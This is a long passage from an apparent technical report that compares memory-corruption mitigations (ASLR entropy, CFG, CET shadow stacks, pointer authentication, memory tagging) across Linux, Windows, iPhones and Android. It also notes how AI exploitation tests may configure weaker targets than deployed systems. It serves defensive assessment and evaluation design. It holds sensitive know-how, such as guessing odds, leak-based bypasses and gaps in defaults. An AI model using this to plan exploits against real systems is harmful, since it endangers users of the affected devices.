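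A 2024 kernel patch removed the forced alignment for 32-bit programs on 64-bit kernels, but in July of that year Dormann showed that it had no effect on 32-bit kernels, where a large C library still had one fixed address. Researchers at the security company Qualys had just used that fixed address to attack OpenSSH on a 32-bit system in a reasonable time. Kernel version 6.11 fixed the problem on 32-bit kernels too, and the 9 bits in the table are Dormann's measurement after that fix.

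### Which distributions raised the setting

Linux sets the number of random address bits with `vm.mmap_rnd_bits` for 64-bit programs and a companion setting for 32-bit programs. *Increase mmap randomization to the maximum supported value*, a proposal by cypherpunks to raise both settings in the privacy-focused distribution Tails, gives the x86 defaults as 28 and 8 bits and the maximums as 32 and 16. Where huge-page alignment removes 9 random bits from a large library's address, the maximums leave 7 bits in a 32-bit program, one fewer than the default provides without that alignment. In a 64-bit program they leave 23, which restores 4 of the 9 lost bits.

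Of the distributions with dated records here, Ubuntu adopted the maximums first. In October 2023, Cascardo, an engineer at Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher, proposed the change on Ubuntu's kernel mailing list because files loaded into 32-bit programs no longer had random addresses. The change reached users in kernel 6.5.0-25, which Ubuntu built in February 2024 and also shipped to users of version 22.04 who had chosen the newer kernel.

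Ubuntu users soon found a compatibility problem, although the Tails proposal had predicted none. Andric reported in *ThreadSanitizer* that programs built with ThreadSanitizer, a tool for finding concurrency bugs, stopped working after the upgrade. Setting the value back to 28 fixed them. Newer versions of the tool support up to 30 bits, and above that they restart the program with ASLR off if they can. A developer's machine may therefore have a lower setting than its distribution's default, or run some programs without randomization.

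Arch Linux adopted the maximums in a January 2024 patch, *Default to maximum amount of ASLR bits* (Steffens, 2024). The main Arch kernel later went back to 28 and 8 bits, as a user pointed out in a bug report on version 6.14.7.arch2-1. Arch's long-term kernel still had the patch in version 6.12.42.

The kernel project merged the same change, a patch by Aquini that made the maximums the default, but Torvalds, who leads the project, reverted it in June 2024. He called it a "wrongheaded workaround" because the alignment patch had already fixed 32-bit programs, and he objected to asking users a technical question they couldn't answer. Distributions that follow the kernel's defaults therefore still have 28 bits of randomness, or about 19 for large libraries.

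As with user namespaces, a container uses its host's setting, so a target run from the same image can have 19 random address bits on one evaluator's machine and 23 on another's.

### Randomizing the kernel

The kernel is also a target, and Ubuntu lists randomizing its address as a separate protection. Linux chooses the address once per boot. On 64-bit x86, it places the kernel's code at a multiple of 2 MB within a 1 GB range, which allows at most 512 positions, or 9 bits.

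Nine bits of address randomization would be very weak protection for an ordinary program. But a wrong guess in the kernel can crash the whole machine, and the kernel has a new address after the restart. An attacker who needs 512 tries on average may cause hundreds of crashes, which would be noticed on most real systems. A test that automatically restarts a crashed virtual machine allows many more guesses than a company's server would.

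Attackers therefore usually try to learn the kernel's address instead of guessing it. Ubuntu makes this harder by restricting ordinary users' access to kernel addresses and log messages. Some researchers have tried to make a disclosed address less useful, for instance by repeatedly re-randomizing the addresses of Linux drivers while the system runs (*Adelie*, 2022).

### When an address leaks

The figures above apply only when the attacker has to guess. If a second flaw reveals one address inside a library, the attacker can calculate every other address in it, because the library moves as a single block. The average number of tries then falls to one, whether the library had 8 random bits or 32.

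A leaked address from one region can also reveal most of another region's address. On the kernels that Binosi and colleagues tested, the distance between the end of the main program and the heap had only 13 bits of randomness. An attacker who learned a heap address therefore had to guess among about 8,000 positions for the program instead of hundreds of millions, which takes under half a minute. Kees Cook raised the randomness to 18 bits in a 2024 kernel change, and the same attack now takes about 15 minutes. The distance between libraries is even less random, with no randomness on the older kernel and 9 bits between a large library and the small ones on the newer kernel.

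*The Predictable Unpredictable*, an article on Linux, argues that the high entropy of 64-bit ASLR makes guessing addresses infeasible, so attackers must find a way to leak them. It also cites 2025 research that found base addresses of Windows system libraries through predictable internal structures.

Entropy measures only resistance to guessing, so whether a test target leaks an address can matter more than its entropy setting. If the target's flaw lets the AI system read memory as well as write it, or the task description includes an address from the running process, raising the setting from 28 to 32 bits makes almost no difference to the score. If the flaw allows only writing and the task description gives no address, the AI system must guess one, find a second flaw or find an attack that needs no address.

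A leaked address also stays useful longer on some systems than on others. On Linux it works until the program restarts, and across many connections if the service forks. On Windows and macOS, a library's address stays valid for every program that loads the library until the machine reboots, which on a server may not happen for months.

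## Control-flow checks on Windows and on x86 Linux

ASLR and stack canaries both depend on a secret, so they stop helping once an attacker can read the program's memory. Control-flow checks limit where the processor may go next, even if the attacker knows every address. According to *SoK* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024), a survey of the checks that deployed systems use, designers assume an attacker who can already read and write the program's data at will. The checks need non-executable memory, because an attacker who could rewrite the program's code could remove them.

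Return addresses and function pointers need separate checks. Programs use function pointers to make indirect calls and jumps, whose destinations aren't fixed in advance. Returns are easier to check because a function should return to the instruction after the call. An indirect call may have many legitimate destinations, and no general method can determine exactly which functions each call should reach. Deployed systems therefore check returns almost exactly and indirect calls only approximately.

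The 80-byte name in the earlier example overwrites a return address, so a check on indirect calls would not stop it. If the program kept a function pointer just after the name, a check on returns would not catch an overwrite of that pointer.

### How Control Flow Guard works

Control Flow Guard (CFG) is the Windows check on indirect calls, which Microsoft first released in November 2014. It works in four steps:

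1. The compiler adds a short check before each indirect call. It also finds every function whose address the program stores or exports, since an indirect call could legitimately go to any of these.
2. The build tools write the addresses of those functions into the program file as a sorted table, whose format Microsoft's *PE metadata* describes.
3. When Windows loads the program, it turns the table into a bitmap that covers the process's memory, with two bits for every 16 bytes. The bits show whether an indirect call may go there.
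4. Just before each indirect call, the check looks up the destination in the bitmap. If the destination is not marked as permitted, Windows ends the program.

One bit for every 16 bytes would be enough if every function started at a multiple of 16 bytes, as compilers normally arrange. The second bit lets Windows handle functions that start elsewhere, such as some written by hand in assembly language.

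CFG is coarse because the whole process shares one list of permitted destinations. If a program uses a function pointer to choose among five menu commands, and the program and its libraries have 20,000 marked functions between them, an attacker who corrupts that pointer can send the call to any of the 20,000, not just the five intended ones. CFG does rule out jumps into the middle of a function, where most gadgets are, so the attacker has to use whole functions. Some of those are still useful to an attacker, such as the ones that start another program.

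Becker and colleagues conclude from earlier research that CFG alone can't stop memory-corruption attacks from achieving arbitrary code execution. They still expect such checks to make attacks harder and some flaws unexploitable, because an attacker may have to develop a new technique for each program.

According to Microsoft's *Control Flow Guard for platform security*, code with and without CFG can run together without trouble, but leaving some code in a process unprotected can open gaps. By default, CFG also treats memory that a program makes executable while running as a permitted destination. This default affects browsers and other programs that generate machine code as they run, but their developers can override it.

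Microsoft has also built a finer-grained version of CFG, eXtended Flow Guard (XFG), which Becker and colleagues studied by reverse-engineering a preview build of Windows 11. Each protected function has a 64-bit label in front of it, derived partly from the types of its inputs and output. Before an indirect call, the program compares this label with the one the call expects. On average, about 1.4 functions shared a label, so an attacker usually had very few functions to choose from. If the labels differ, XFG checks the old CFG bitmap and still allows calls to functions that have only CFG. The preview version had no official documentation, and Microsoft's developer guidance on CFG describes only the coarse check.

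### Shadow stacks and indirect branch tracking

Windows Control Flow Guard (CFG) is implemented mostly in software. With Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET), the processor checks returns using a shadow stack, and indirect calls and jumps using indirect branch tracking (IBT).

With a shadow stack, each call instruction stores the return address on both the ordinary stack and a protected second stack. When the function returns, the processor compares the two copies and raises a fault if they differ. In the 80-byte name example, the overflow changes only the copy on the ordinary stack, so the program stops instead of jumping to the attacker's address, even if the attacker knows the canary's value or the memory layout.

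The processor also prevents ordinary write instructions from changing the shadow stack, whose pages are specially marked. Most existing programs work with a shadow stack without recompilation, because the processor changes what the ordinary call and return instructions do. The exceptions are programs that manipulate their own return addresses, for example to switch tasks or handle errors.

IBT works more like CFG. The compiler places a 4-byte instruction, ENDBR, at the start of every function that an indirect call might reach. If an indirect call or jump lands on any other instruction, the processor raises a fault. The check doesn't distinguish one marked function from another, so IBT is as coarse as CFG.

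Libraries make this coarseness worse, because the compiler can't know which of a library's functions other programs will call. *NOPoutNG*, by Gaidis, Gabbay and colleagues, gives the example of the database program redis-server and musl, a small C library. Musl exports 1,664 functions and redis-server uses 233 of them, but IBT permits indirect calls to all 1,664. The paper's tool leaves functions unmarked until there is evidence that the program uses them, and it removed up to 86% of the permitted destinations in the programs tested.

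Intel introduced both features with its 11th-generation chips, and AMD has had shadow stacks since Zen 3. Microsoft's hardware requirements specify the mobile versions of Intel's 11th generation, so a desktop computer of that generation may lack these features. The Linux kernel's developers note that some processors have only one of the two. Older processors ignore the ENDBR instruction, so developers can ship one version of a program for all machines, though it runs without the protection on old ones.

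### What Windows 11 enforces for programs

Almost all the program files that come with Windows 11 have CFG. Becker and colleagues checked every 64-bit x86 program and library that contains executable code in preview build 23440.

| Files in the preview build | No check on indirect calls | CFG only | XFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 2.68% | 11.59% | 85.73% |
| All libraries | 2.62% | 11.68% | 85.70% |
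| Libraries in the system folder | 0.91% | 2.06% | 97.04% |

These figures, published in August 2024, are shares of files in one preview build. They don't cover software from other companies or show how many machines in use have the protections active. Becker and colleagues didn't measure how many of the Windows files support shadow stacks.

Other companies' developers decide whether their programs use CFG. Microsoft "strongly" encourages it, but developers have to add the `/guard:cf` option when they compile and link. Developers who write in other languages also have to turn it on, and Rust's *control-flow-guard*, for example, documents a separate flag. Windows can't add the checks to a program whose developer left them out, so an old or carelessly built program has no CFG even on a fully updated machine.

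Shadow stacks are also opt-in for the developer. On processors that support them, Windows by default gives a shadow stack only to programs marked CET_COMPAT, a flag the developer sets when linking. Existing code usually works with shadow stacks without changes.

Windows can apply shadow stacks to a program in two modes. In compatibility mode, a mismatch ends the program only if it occurs in a file that has the mark, so an old, unmarked add-on inside a marked program can still return to the wrong place. In strict mode, a mismatch anywhere in the process ends the program. A marked program normally runs in compatibility mode unless someone requests strict mode.

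Microsoft's descriptions can make the protection sound stronger than it is under these conditions. Its page on kernel protection says that user-mode stacks "are protected", without mentioning the mark in the same sentence. An evaluator who compiles a flawed program for Windows without these options gets a target with no CFG and no shadow stack. That target resembles a third-party program built the same way, but not the software that comes with Windows.

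### Shadow stacks in the Windows kernel

Windows 11 can also give its kernel a shadow stack, but Microsoft's *Kernel Mode Hardware-enforced Stack Protection* describes this feature as off by default. Turning it on requires:

- the 2022 update of Windows 11 or a newer version
- a processor with shadow stacks
- virtualization-based security, which runs a small secure kernel separately from the main one
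- hypervisor-enforced code integrity (HVCI), which uses that separation to check kernel code before it runs

Windows 11 turns on the two virtualization features by default on new installations that meet their requirements. Many recent computers could therefore run kernel shadow stacks but don't, because their owners haven't turned them on.

The main obstacle is drivers, the kernel code that operates hardware. A few legitimate drivers change return addresses on purpose, for example to hide how their code works. With the protection on, a mismatch in the kernel crashes the machine, so Windows keeps a list of known incompatible drivers and blocks them from loading. It also does not allow the protection to be turned on if one of them is already installed.

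Some organisations do turn it on. An audit file from the security company Tenable lists "Enabled in enforcement mode" as the value in the CIS benchmark, a set of recommended settings for Windows 11 Enterprise. Office computers whose administrators follow that benchmark may have stronger protections than home computers with the same version of Windows.

| Protection on Windows 11 | Default | Who can change it |
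|---|---|---|
| CFG in Microsoft's files | On in nearly all | Microsoft |
| CFG in other programs | Off unless built in | The program's developer |
| Shadow stack for a program | On if the program is marked and the processor supports it | The program's developer; an administrator can also set it |
| Shadow stack for the kernel | Off | The computer's owner or administrator |

### What the Linux kernel supports

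According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*, the 64-bit kernel supports one CET feature, shadow stacks, only for ordinary programs and the other, indirect branch tracking (IBT), only for its own code.

The Linux kernel has enabled IBT for its own code by default since version 6.2, Gaidis and colleagues report. On a processor with IBT, an attacker who corrupts a function pointer in the kernel can redirect the call only to a marked function. The kernel has no CET shadow stack, so an attacker who corrupts a return address there faces only older protections, such as canaries and kernel address randomization.

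The Linux kernel also supports finer checks. An option in the Clang compiler compares function types, and FineIBT adds a similar comparison to IBT. In September 2023, Becker and colleagues found that the Clang option was off by default in Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and Arch.

Unlike the kernel, which has the reverse protections, Linux programs can have a shadow stack, supported since kernel version 6.6, but no processor check on indirect calls. An attacker who corrupts a function pointer in an ordinary Linux program can therefore send the call to any executable address, including the middle of a function. On Windows, CFG would block a call into the middle of a function in a protected program.

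### Why the C library decides

Even shadow stacks need more than kernel support. The kernel starts every program with the feature off, even if the program file is marked as compatible, so the C library has to turn it on. On most distributions that library is glibc, the GNU C library, which also provides the loader.

Glibc's developers added the necessary code for version 2.39, but Phoronix's *Glibc Updated For Recent Linux CET Shadow Stack Support* reported that a follow-up change left it inactive by default. Lu (2023), in *x86/cet*, explained that developers had marked many programs and libraries as compatible without properly testing them, and some would crash or misbehave with the protection active. Lu added that distributions could reverse the change when this was no longer a problem. Until they do, users who want a shadow stack have to request it through an environment variable, a setting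 that programs read when they start.

Requesting shadow stacks may not be enough to enable them. The glibc manual once described an "on" setting that forced shadow stacks even if the program or its libraries didn't support them. A later correction removed that description because glibc had never implemented the behaviour, and added that shadow stacks are disabled by default.

Musl, the C library that Alpine uses, doesn't have the feature. Moeini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] x86_64* proposed adding it that September as an option that has to be turned on when building musl. Alpine's packages are built without `-fcf-protection`, so they don't carry the compiler's marks either.

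### Ubuntu as a worked case

Nearly every program in Ubuntu is built to support CET, but the protection is active in almost none of them. Ubuntu's documentation lists `-fcf-protection` among the default compiler options and describes it as generating instructions "to support" CET, but doesn't mention enforcement. The community comparison of distributions dates the option to 2019. A proposal on Python's developer forum, *Add x86_64 Shadow Stack support for Linux*, gives Ubuntu 24.04 instead, though its writer was unsure. Either way, packages in Ubuntu 26.04 are built with it.

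Suppose someone installs Ubuntu 26.04 on a laptop with an 11th-generation Intel chip and starts a network service from an official package. The table goes through the layers that each feature needs.

| Layer | Shadow stack | Indirect branch tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Yes | Yes |
| Service and its libraries | Built in | Built in |
| Kernel | Available to programs | Not available to programs |
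| C library | Off by default | Can't turn it on without the kernel |
| Running service | Not enforced | Not enforced |

The last two shadow stack entries assume that Ubuntu has kept glibc's default. In July 2026, Fedora's developers were planning to patch glibc to turn the feature on, so glibc's own default was still off then. Ubuntu's compiler documentation mentions no such patch.

On Linux, each running process has a status file with a line that lists its active CET features, and `shstk` appears there if the process has a shadow stack. Tools that inspect the program file, such as `readelf`, show only whether the program is marked as compatible with CET. If an evaluator reports "CET: yes" after inspecting only the file, the running target may still lack the protection.

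A container gets its kernel and ASLR setting from the host but its C library from its image. A target in an Alpine image therefore has no shadow stack, even if all of the host's own programs have one.

An AI test that runs a Linux target with a shadow stack on is stricter than Ubuntu's default in that respect.

### Fedora's plan to turn shadow stacks on

No major Linux distribution discussed here turns on shadow stacks for ordinary programs by default in late 2026. Fedora is the closest. It has built packages with `-fcf-protection` since 2018, and its *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* (2026) proposed enforcing shadow stacks starting in Fedora 45. According to Arch Linux's *Cherry-pick commit for Shadow Stack support*, Arch packages also support the feature, but users have to set an environment variable to turn it on.

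Under Fedora's plan, the loader would check a program and all the libraries it needs at start-up, and the process would get a shadow stack only if all of them had the compatibility mark. Otherwise, the process would run without the protection and the user would see no warning. The linker drops the mark from a program or library if any of the object files it joins is unmarked, so one hand-written assembly file without the right annotation is enough to remove it.

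A different problem arises when a program loads an unmarked library after it has started. The shadow stack is already on, so the library fails to load and the user sees an error. In the public discussion of Fedora's *F45 Change Proposal* (2026), one commenter warned that this would probably affect many Python developers, who install add-on modules compiled by others that Python loads while it runs. Another pointed to OpenSSL, the encryption library, because companies supply their own modules for it.

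The disagreement was mostly about how much would break and how much Fedora would gain. In the ticket, *Change* (amoloney, 2026), three members of Fedora's steering committee at first voted against the plan. One argued that the plan would leave out much of the system because Rust's compiler didn't yet produce marked libraries. That member estimated that most of the GNOME desktop and all the package-management tools used unmarked Rust libraries, so they would run without shadow stacks. The plan's supporters replied that they had already tested a modified Rust compiler. Of more than 3,500 packages they rebuilt, about 30 failed, all for unrelated reasons.

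The committee approved the plan in late July by eight votes to none, but moved it to Fedora 46, so Fedora 45 keeps the old default. It also required the developers to fix compatibility with Nvidia's drivers and with precompiled Python modules before Fedora 46's deadline.

Even after the change, some of the most exposed programs would not be covered. Fedora lists Firefox and Chrome as incompatible, partly because their JavaScript engines generate code as they run. It proposes to build Firefox without the shadow stack mark until Firefox's developers have fixed this. The plan also leaves IBT for a later release, so Fedora programs with a shadow stack would still have no check on their indirect calls.

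## Signed pointers and tagged memory on phones and Apple computers

The shadow stacks and indirect branch tracking described above are features of x86 processors. Phones and Apple's newer computers have Arm processors, which offer different hardware protections. With pointer authentication (PAC), the processor signs a pointer and checks the signature before the program uses it. With memory tagging (MTE), the processor labels each small block of memory and checks that any pointer used to access the block has the same label. Apple and Google both support these features, but Apple turns them on for much more of its software.

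### How pointer authentication works

A 64-bit pointer has more bits than an address needs, so its top bits are normally padding. Pointer authentication uses them to hold a signature, a short code that depends on a secret key. It works in four steps, as Gallucci explains in *ARM64e ABI and Pointer Authentication (PAC)*:

1. The operating system loads secret keys into processor registers that ordinary programs can't read.
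2. Before a program stores a pointer, it runs a signing instruction. The processor calculates the signature from the pointer, one of the keys and a 64-bit context value, which is often the address where the program will store the pointer.
3. The processor writes the signature into the pointer's unused top bits.
4. Before the program uses the pointer, it runs a checking instruction with the same key and context value. The processor recalculates the signature and restores the padding if it matches. If it doesn't match, the program crashes.

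In the 80-byte name example, the overflow replaces a signed return address with an unsigned one, so the program crashes instead of jumping to it. An attacker who can read the program's memory can find a canary's value but not the signing key.

That attacker can still copy a pointer that the program has already signed, but the context value limits where the copy will work. If the context value includes the storage address, the signature is wrong at any other address. The attacker may still be able to put an old return address back in the exact stack position where an earlier call stored it. A shadow stack would catch this, because it holds the return address of the current call.

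### The chance of guessing a signature

An attacker with no signed pointer to copy can try to guess a signature. The odds of success follow the same formula as for ASLR, with signature bits in place of random address bits.

The number of signature bits depends on the address size. A 64-bit pointer uses *a* bits for the address and one bit to show whether it belongs to the kernel or to a program, which leaves 63 − *a* bits for the signature. Some systems also set aside the top eight bits for other uses, such as memory tags, which leaves 55 − *a*. The table applies these formulas to two common address sizes. Its times assume 300 tries a second, the same rate as for ASLR, and new keys for each try.

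| Address size | Top byte | Signature bits | Chance per guess | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | Set aside | 7 | 1 in 128 | Under a second |
| 48 bits | Free | 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 2 minutes |
| 39 bits | Set aside | 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 4 minutes |
| 39 bits | Free | 24 | 1 in 16.8 million | 16 hours |

Linux sets aside the top byte of each pointer in ordinary programs, which leaves fewer bits for the signature. Many Android phones use 39-bit addresses, so their programs can have 16-bit signatures, while programs on a Linux server with 48-bit addresses get only 7 bits. The smaller address space makes signatures stronger but leaves fewer bits for ASLR.

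As with ASLR, these times apply only if the program restarts after each crash, but some attackers can avoid the crashes. Processors save time by running some instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them, and they discard the results if it doesn't. In *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a 2025 post on its security blog, Apple acknowledges that its original implementation of pointer authentication leaked timing differences while instructions ran early in this way. An attacker could use these differences to identify the valid signature without crashing the program, in which case the signature's length offers little protection.

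### What Apple signs by default

Apple first used pointer authentication in the A12 chip in 2018. According to Apple's *Operating system integrity*, part of its platform security guide, system software and built-in apps use it to protect return addresses and function pointers. The processor has five secret 128-bit keys, and each kind of pointer has its own combination of key and context value. Three of them show the range:

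| Pointer | Key | Context value |
|---|---|---|
| Return address | IB | Storage address |
| Ordinary function pointer | IA | 0 |
| Entry in a C++ object's table of functions | IA | Storage address plus a hash of the function's name |

An ordinary function pointer has the weakest protection of the three. Its context value is always zero, so an attacker can replace one signed function pointer with another from the same program, and the check will succeed. Apple probably chose zero because C programs often copy function pointers, which would break a signature tied to the storage address. Return addresses don't move. They are also signed with B keys, which are different for each process, so a return address signed in one process is not valid in another.

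Apple's guide mentions only Apple's own software as using these signatures. Other developers must opt in to Apple's stronger protections through the Enhanced Security settings in Xcode, Apple's development tool. A flaw in a third-party messaging app may therefore be easier to exploit than the same flaw in Apple's Messages. An attacker who takes over the app can still do only what the app is allowed to do, and the kernel, the usual next target, has signed pointers.

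iPhones also restrict which code can run at all. On iOS, the system checks a signature on all code before running it, and a component called the Page Protection Layer stops anyone from changing that code in memory afterwards, even if they have compromised the kernel. On devices with an A15, M2 or later chip, the Secure Page Table Monitor does this work with less code for an attacker to target.

Macs don't have this restriction, because Apple designed macOS to run any code. An attacker can therefore run new machine code more easily on a Mac than on an iPhone with a related chip, though both protect their page tables, the records that determine which memory is writable or executable.

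### How memory tagging works

Pointer authentication detects a corrupted pointer only when the program is about to use it, while memory tagging can detect the bad write itself. *Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in AArch64 Linux* (Frascino and Marinas, 2020) describes the basic design, in which each 16-byte block of memory has a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. A pointer to that memory holds a tag in its top byte, and the processor compares the two tags whenever the program reads or writes through the pointer.

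Suppose a program requests 64 bytes of heap memory for the user's name. The allocator, the code that hands out heap memory, tags the four 16-byte blocks with 5 and gives the program a pointer with the same tag. The next piece of memory is tagged 9. If someone sends an 80-byte name, byte 65 lands in a block tagged 9, and the processor reports that the pointer's tag doesn't match.

Tagging also catches use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has given back. When the allocator reuses that memory, it changes the tag, so the tag in an old pointer no longer matches.

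Unlike the checks on code pointers, tagging also protects ordinary data. An overflow into a neighbouring record that stores who is an administrator causes a tag mismatch. But if a name overflows into the administrator setting in the same record, the processor detects no mismatch because both fields share one tag.

Tagging the heap also doesn't protect the stack, so it wouldn't detect the error in the original example, where the name is on the stack. According to Android's guide for app developers, *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)*, developers have to rebuild their code with extra instructions to detect stack errors.

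### How often tags catch an error

With only 16 possible tags, two random ones match 1 time in 16, so a bad access has a 15 in 16 (93.75%) chance of detection. Android's documentation for phone makers, *Arm Memory Tagging Extension*, gives about 93% for this setting.

Android's default setting instead gives neighbouring pieces of memory different tags, so an overflow into the next piece always causes a mismatch. This leaves only half of the tags available for any one location, so a use-after-free error has about a 1 in 8 chance of going undetected instead of 1 in 16.

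Attacks often need several bad accesses. If each has an independent 1 in 16 chance of matching the memory's tag, two will both match 1 time in 256, and three will all match 1 time in 4,096. Restarts help the attacker by allowing repeated tries. An attack that needs only one match has a 64% chance of succeeding within 16 tries and a 96% chance within 50. An automated attacker could make 50 tries in seconds if the target restarted quickly. On a real phone, each failed try is a crash that the system may log.

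The odds also depend on when the processor acts on a mismatch. It has three modes:

- In synchronous mode, it stops the program at the bad access.
- In asynchronous mode, the program continues until it next enters the kernel, for example to open a file, and only then crashes. An attacker may be able to do damage in between.
- In asymmetric mode, it checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously.

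Android's documentation recommends running memory tagging in asynchronous mode on phones in use because it slows them down less than synchronous mode, or in asymmetric mode where the processor supports it. Apple rejected asynchronous checking because it leaves a delay between an invalid memory access and its detection.

GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, uses memory tagging heavily, and its developers consider the 4-bit tag the main limitation of tagging. In a 2025 forum post, they suggested that future tags could take over the bits that pointer authentication uses. An 8-bit tag, for example, would match at random 1 time in 256. They argued that checks on code pointers are "ultimately a dead end" because attackers have too many other targets, and that tagging is a stronger general protection.

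### What changed with the iPhone 17

Apple calls its version of memory tagging Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). It is on by default in all iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air, which Apple introduced in September 2025. It requires an A19, M5 or later chip and covers the kernel and more than 70 system processes. Developers of other apps can opt in through Xcode.

The first of MIE's three parts is a set of memory allocators that keep different types of data on separate pages. After a use-after-free error, an attacker usually wants a different type of data to occupy the same memory, and this separation often prevents that. Apple introduced the kernel's version in iOS 15 and the version for ordinary programs in iOS 17, so older iPhones have them too. But iOS pages are 16 KB, far larger than most pieces of data, so this method can't separate small pieces of the same type.

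Memory tags fill that gap. Apple uses Enhanced MTE, a revised specification that it worked on with Arm, and always runs it in synchronous mode. In the original version, the processor did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker with an out-of-bounds error could reach that memory freely. Under the revised rules, reaching untagged memory from a tagged region requires that region's tag.

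Apple also tries to keep the tags secret, since an attacker who knows them doesn't have to guess. The chip's design prevents tag values from affecting speculative execution, which leaked signatures in pointer authentication, and the system often reseeds its random number generator so attackers can't predict new tags. Apple contrasts this with Google's Pixel phones, where researchers used timing leaks to bypass tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

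Apple's own attack team tested MIE by trying to adapt real spyware attacks from the previous three years, whose developers had spent millions of dollars on them. These attacks chain several flaws together, and the team could not rebuild any of the chains, even by swapping in new flaws. A few memory errors still had some effect, but too unreliably to support a working attack. Apple was testing its own product, and attackers may find methods that its team did not, but the team was trying to build what an attacker needs, a complete working chain.

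### How Android protects code pointers

On Android, the protection of code pointers varies by component because phone makers configure their own builds. Google's build settings are the best guide to the protections in the system's own programs, and several independent versions of Android publish copies of these settings. A change in OmniROM's copy, *Use -march=armv9-a for Armv9-A arch variant*, shows that builds for Armv9, a recent generation of Arm processors, turn on return address signing and branch target identification (BTI). BTI is Arm's counterpart to Intel's indirect branch tracking. Builds for the older Armv8.2 generation turn on neither protection, according to AICP's copy of the settings for Rust code.

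Armv9 builds also omit stack canaries, on the grounds that signed return addresses make them unnecessary. A "no canary" result from a scanning tool therefore doesn't by itself indicate a weakness in such a program, though it might on x86 Linux.

A phone with an Armv9 processor doesn't necessarily run software compiled for Armv9. In March 2025, Kosiński (2025), in *Add build flags for arch variant on Zuma and Zuma Pro*, noted that Google's compilers still treated the chips in the Pixel 8 and Pixel 9 as Armv8.2 because of various technical problems. His change added a way to compile for Armv9 instead. This fits GrapheneOS's account earlier that year that Google's standard Pixel software signed return addresses only in the kernel and did not use BTI. GrapheneOS's developers enabled both in ordinary programs too, though they called BTI "an extremely weak security feature" that was easy to turn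 on.

According to a comment in e Foundation's copy of Android's build code, Google switched off BTI in one type of build because suppliers of copy-protection software were using pieces of the system's libraries as gadgets, which is the kind of code reuse BTI is meant to prevent. Google kept return-address signing in that build.

Both protections can also be present in a program but inactive. Older Arm processors ignore the instructions (OmniROM's *[arm64] Build NDK with PAuth and BTI*), so developers can build one version of a program for all phones. An Android emulator that runs an x86 version of the system has neither protection, because both are features of Arm processors.

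### Checks in the Android kernel

Android's kernel checks function pointers more precisely than BTI does. Before an indirect call, it checks that the function's input and output types match those the call expects, and crashes if they don't. Tolvanen (2018), an engineer on Android's security team, reported when Google introduced the check that 55% of indirect calls in an Android kernel could reach at most 5 functions, and 80% could reach at most 20. Under BTI or Intel's equivalent, each of those calls could reach every marked function.

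Android's *Control flow integrity in the kernel* describes one implementation for Linux 6.0 and older, and another for Linux 6.1 and later that makes kernels faster to build. Google's generic kernel turns control flow integrity on by default, according to Android's 2025 documentation. The main Linux distributions left the equivalent option off in 2023, so an Android phone's kernel can be better protected against corrupted function pointers than a Linux server's.

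Android offers a shadow stack that protects return addresses without special hardware. Android's *ShadowCallStack* explains that the compiler adds code to save each return address to a separate stack and load it from there when the function returns. The function ignores the copy on the ordinary stack, whereas Intel's version compares the two. The 80-byte name would therefore overwrite an unused address, and the function would return normally, though the overflow could have damaged other data.

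The shadow stack is ordinary memory, so its safety depends on attackers not finding it. The program keeps the stack's location in a processor register that the compiler reserves. Old code may use that register for something else, so Google recommends the protection only for self-contained components. GrapheneOS uses both the shadow stack and signed return addresses in the kernel, while Google's Pixel software did not combine them in early 2025.

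The compatibility requirements for Android 12.1, in Android's *Security Features*, "strongly recommended" but did not require that phone makers use the function type check and the shadow stack in the kernel. Google's compatibility test suite has no specific test for either. The kernel documentation also describes a permissive mode, in which a failed type check produces a warning instead of a crash, and says phone makers must not use it in products.

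### Where Android uses memory tagging

The Pixel 8, released in 2023, was the first production phone on which users could turn on memory tagging, according to Brand (2023) of Project Zero, Google's security research team. Google's August 2026 list of phones known to support memory tagging has 13 models, all Pixels from the Pixel 8 to the Pixel 10a. GrapheneOS's developers say that the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, a chip from Qualcomm, which supplies many other phone makers, also supports it.

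GrapheneOS's developers wrote in *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards and may be skipped* that Google never started using tagging by default on Pixels. Android's documentation can give the impression that tagging is already active on these phones, because it lists components that have used asynchronous tagging since Android 12, including Bluetooth and NFC software and most networking services. According to the documentation, tagging is off by default for other programs and for apps, unless their developers request it.

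The two accounts are compatible if those components are built to use tagging but the phone doesn't turn the feature on. Google's guide for app developers supports this reading, since it says some devices leave tagging off and let developers restart with it on. Android 16 added Advanced Protection Mode, an option for users at higher risk that turns on tagging for a few system processes.

Google's generic kernel supports memory tagging, but by default it only reports the first tag mismatch and then stops checking tags. A phone maker can configure the kernel to crash instead. Under the default setting, an attack that triggers a mismatch could continue without further tag checks.

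The Pixel 11 launched in August 2026 without support for memory tagging, and GrapheneOS's developers concluded that Google had almost certainly cut it from the hardware to save money. The hardware did support tagging, and Google enabled it in a December 2026 update, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support*. Google still uses tagging only for a small part of Android and only in Advanced Protection Mode, while GrapheneOS applies it by default to the whole kernel and nearly every core system process.

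### New phones and phones in use

The protections differ enough between models that phones belong to several target populations:

| Device | Signed code pointers | Memory tagging |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone with an A11 or older chip | No | No |
| iPhone with an A12 to A18 chip | Apple's own software | No |
| iPhone with an A19 or later chip | Apple's own software | On for the kernel and over 70 system processes |
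| Mac with an M1 to M4 chip | Apple's own software | No |
| Mac with an M5 or later chip | Apple's own software | On for the kernel and other key targets |
| Pixel 8 and 9 | Return addresses in the kernel (early 2025) | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Other Android phones | Depends on the chip and the phone maker | Absent on most, otherwise usually off |

Neither Apple's security guide nor Android's documentation on tagging gives the number of devices in each row. In December 2026, iPhones with memory tagging had been on sale for only about 15 months, and people commonly keep phones for several years, so most iPhones in use probably didn't have it. Owners of Android phones that support tagging usually have to turn it on themselves.

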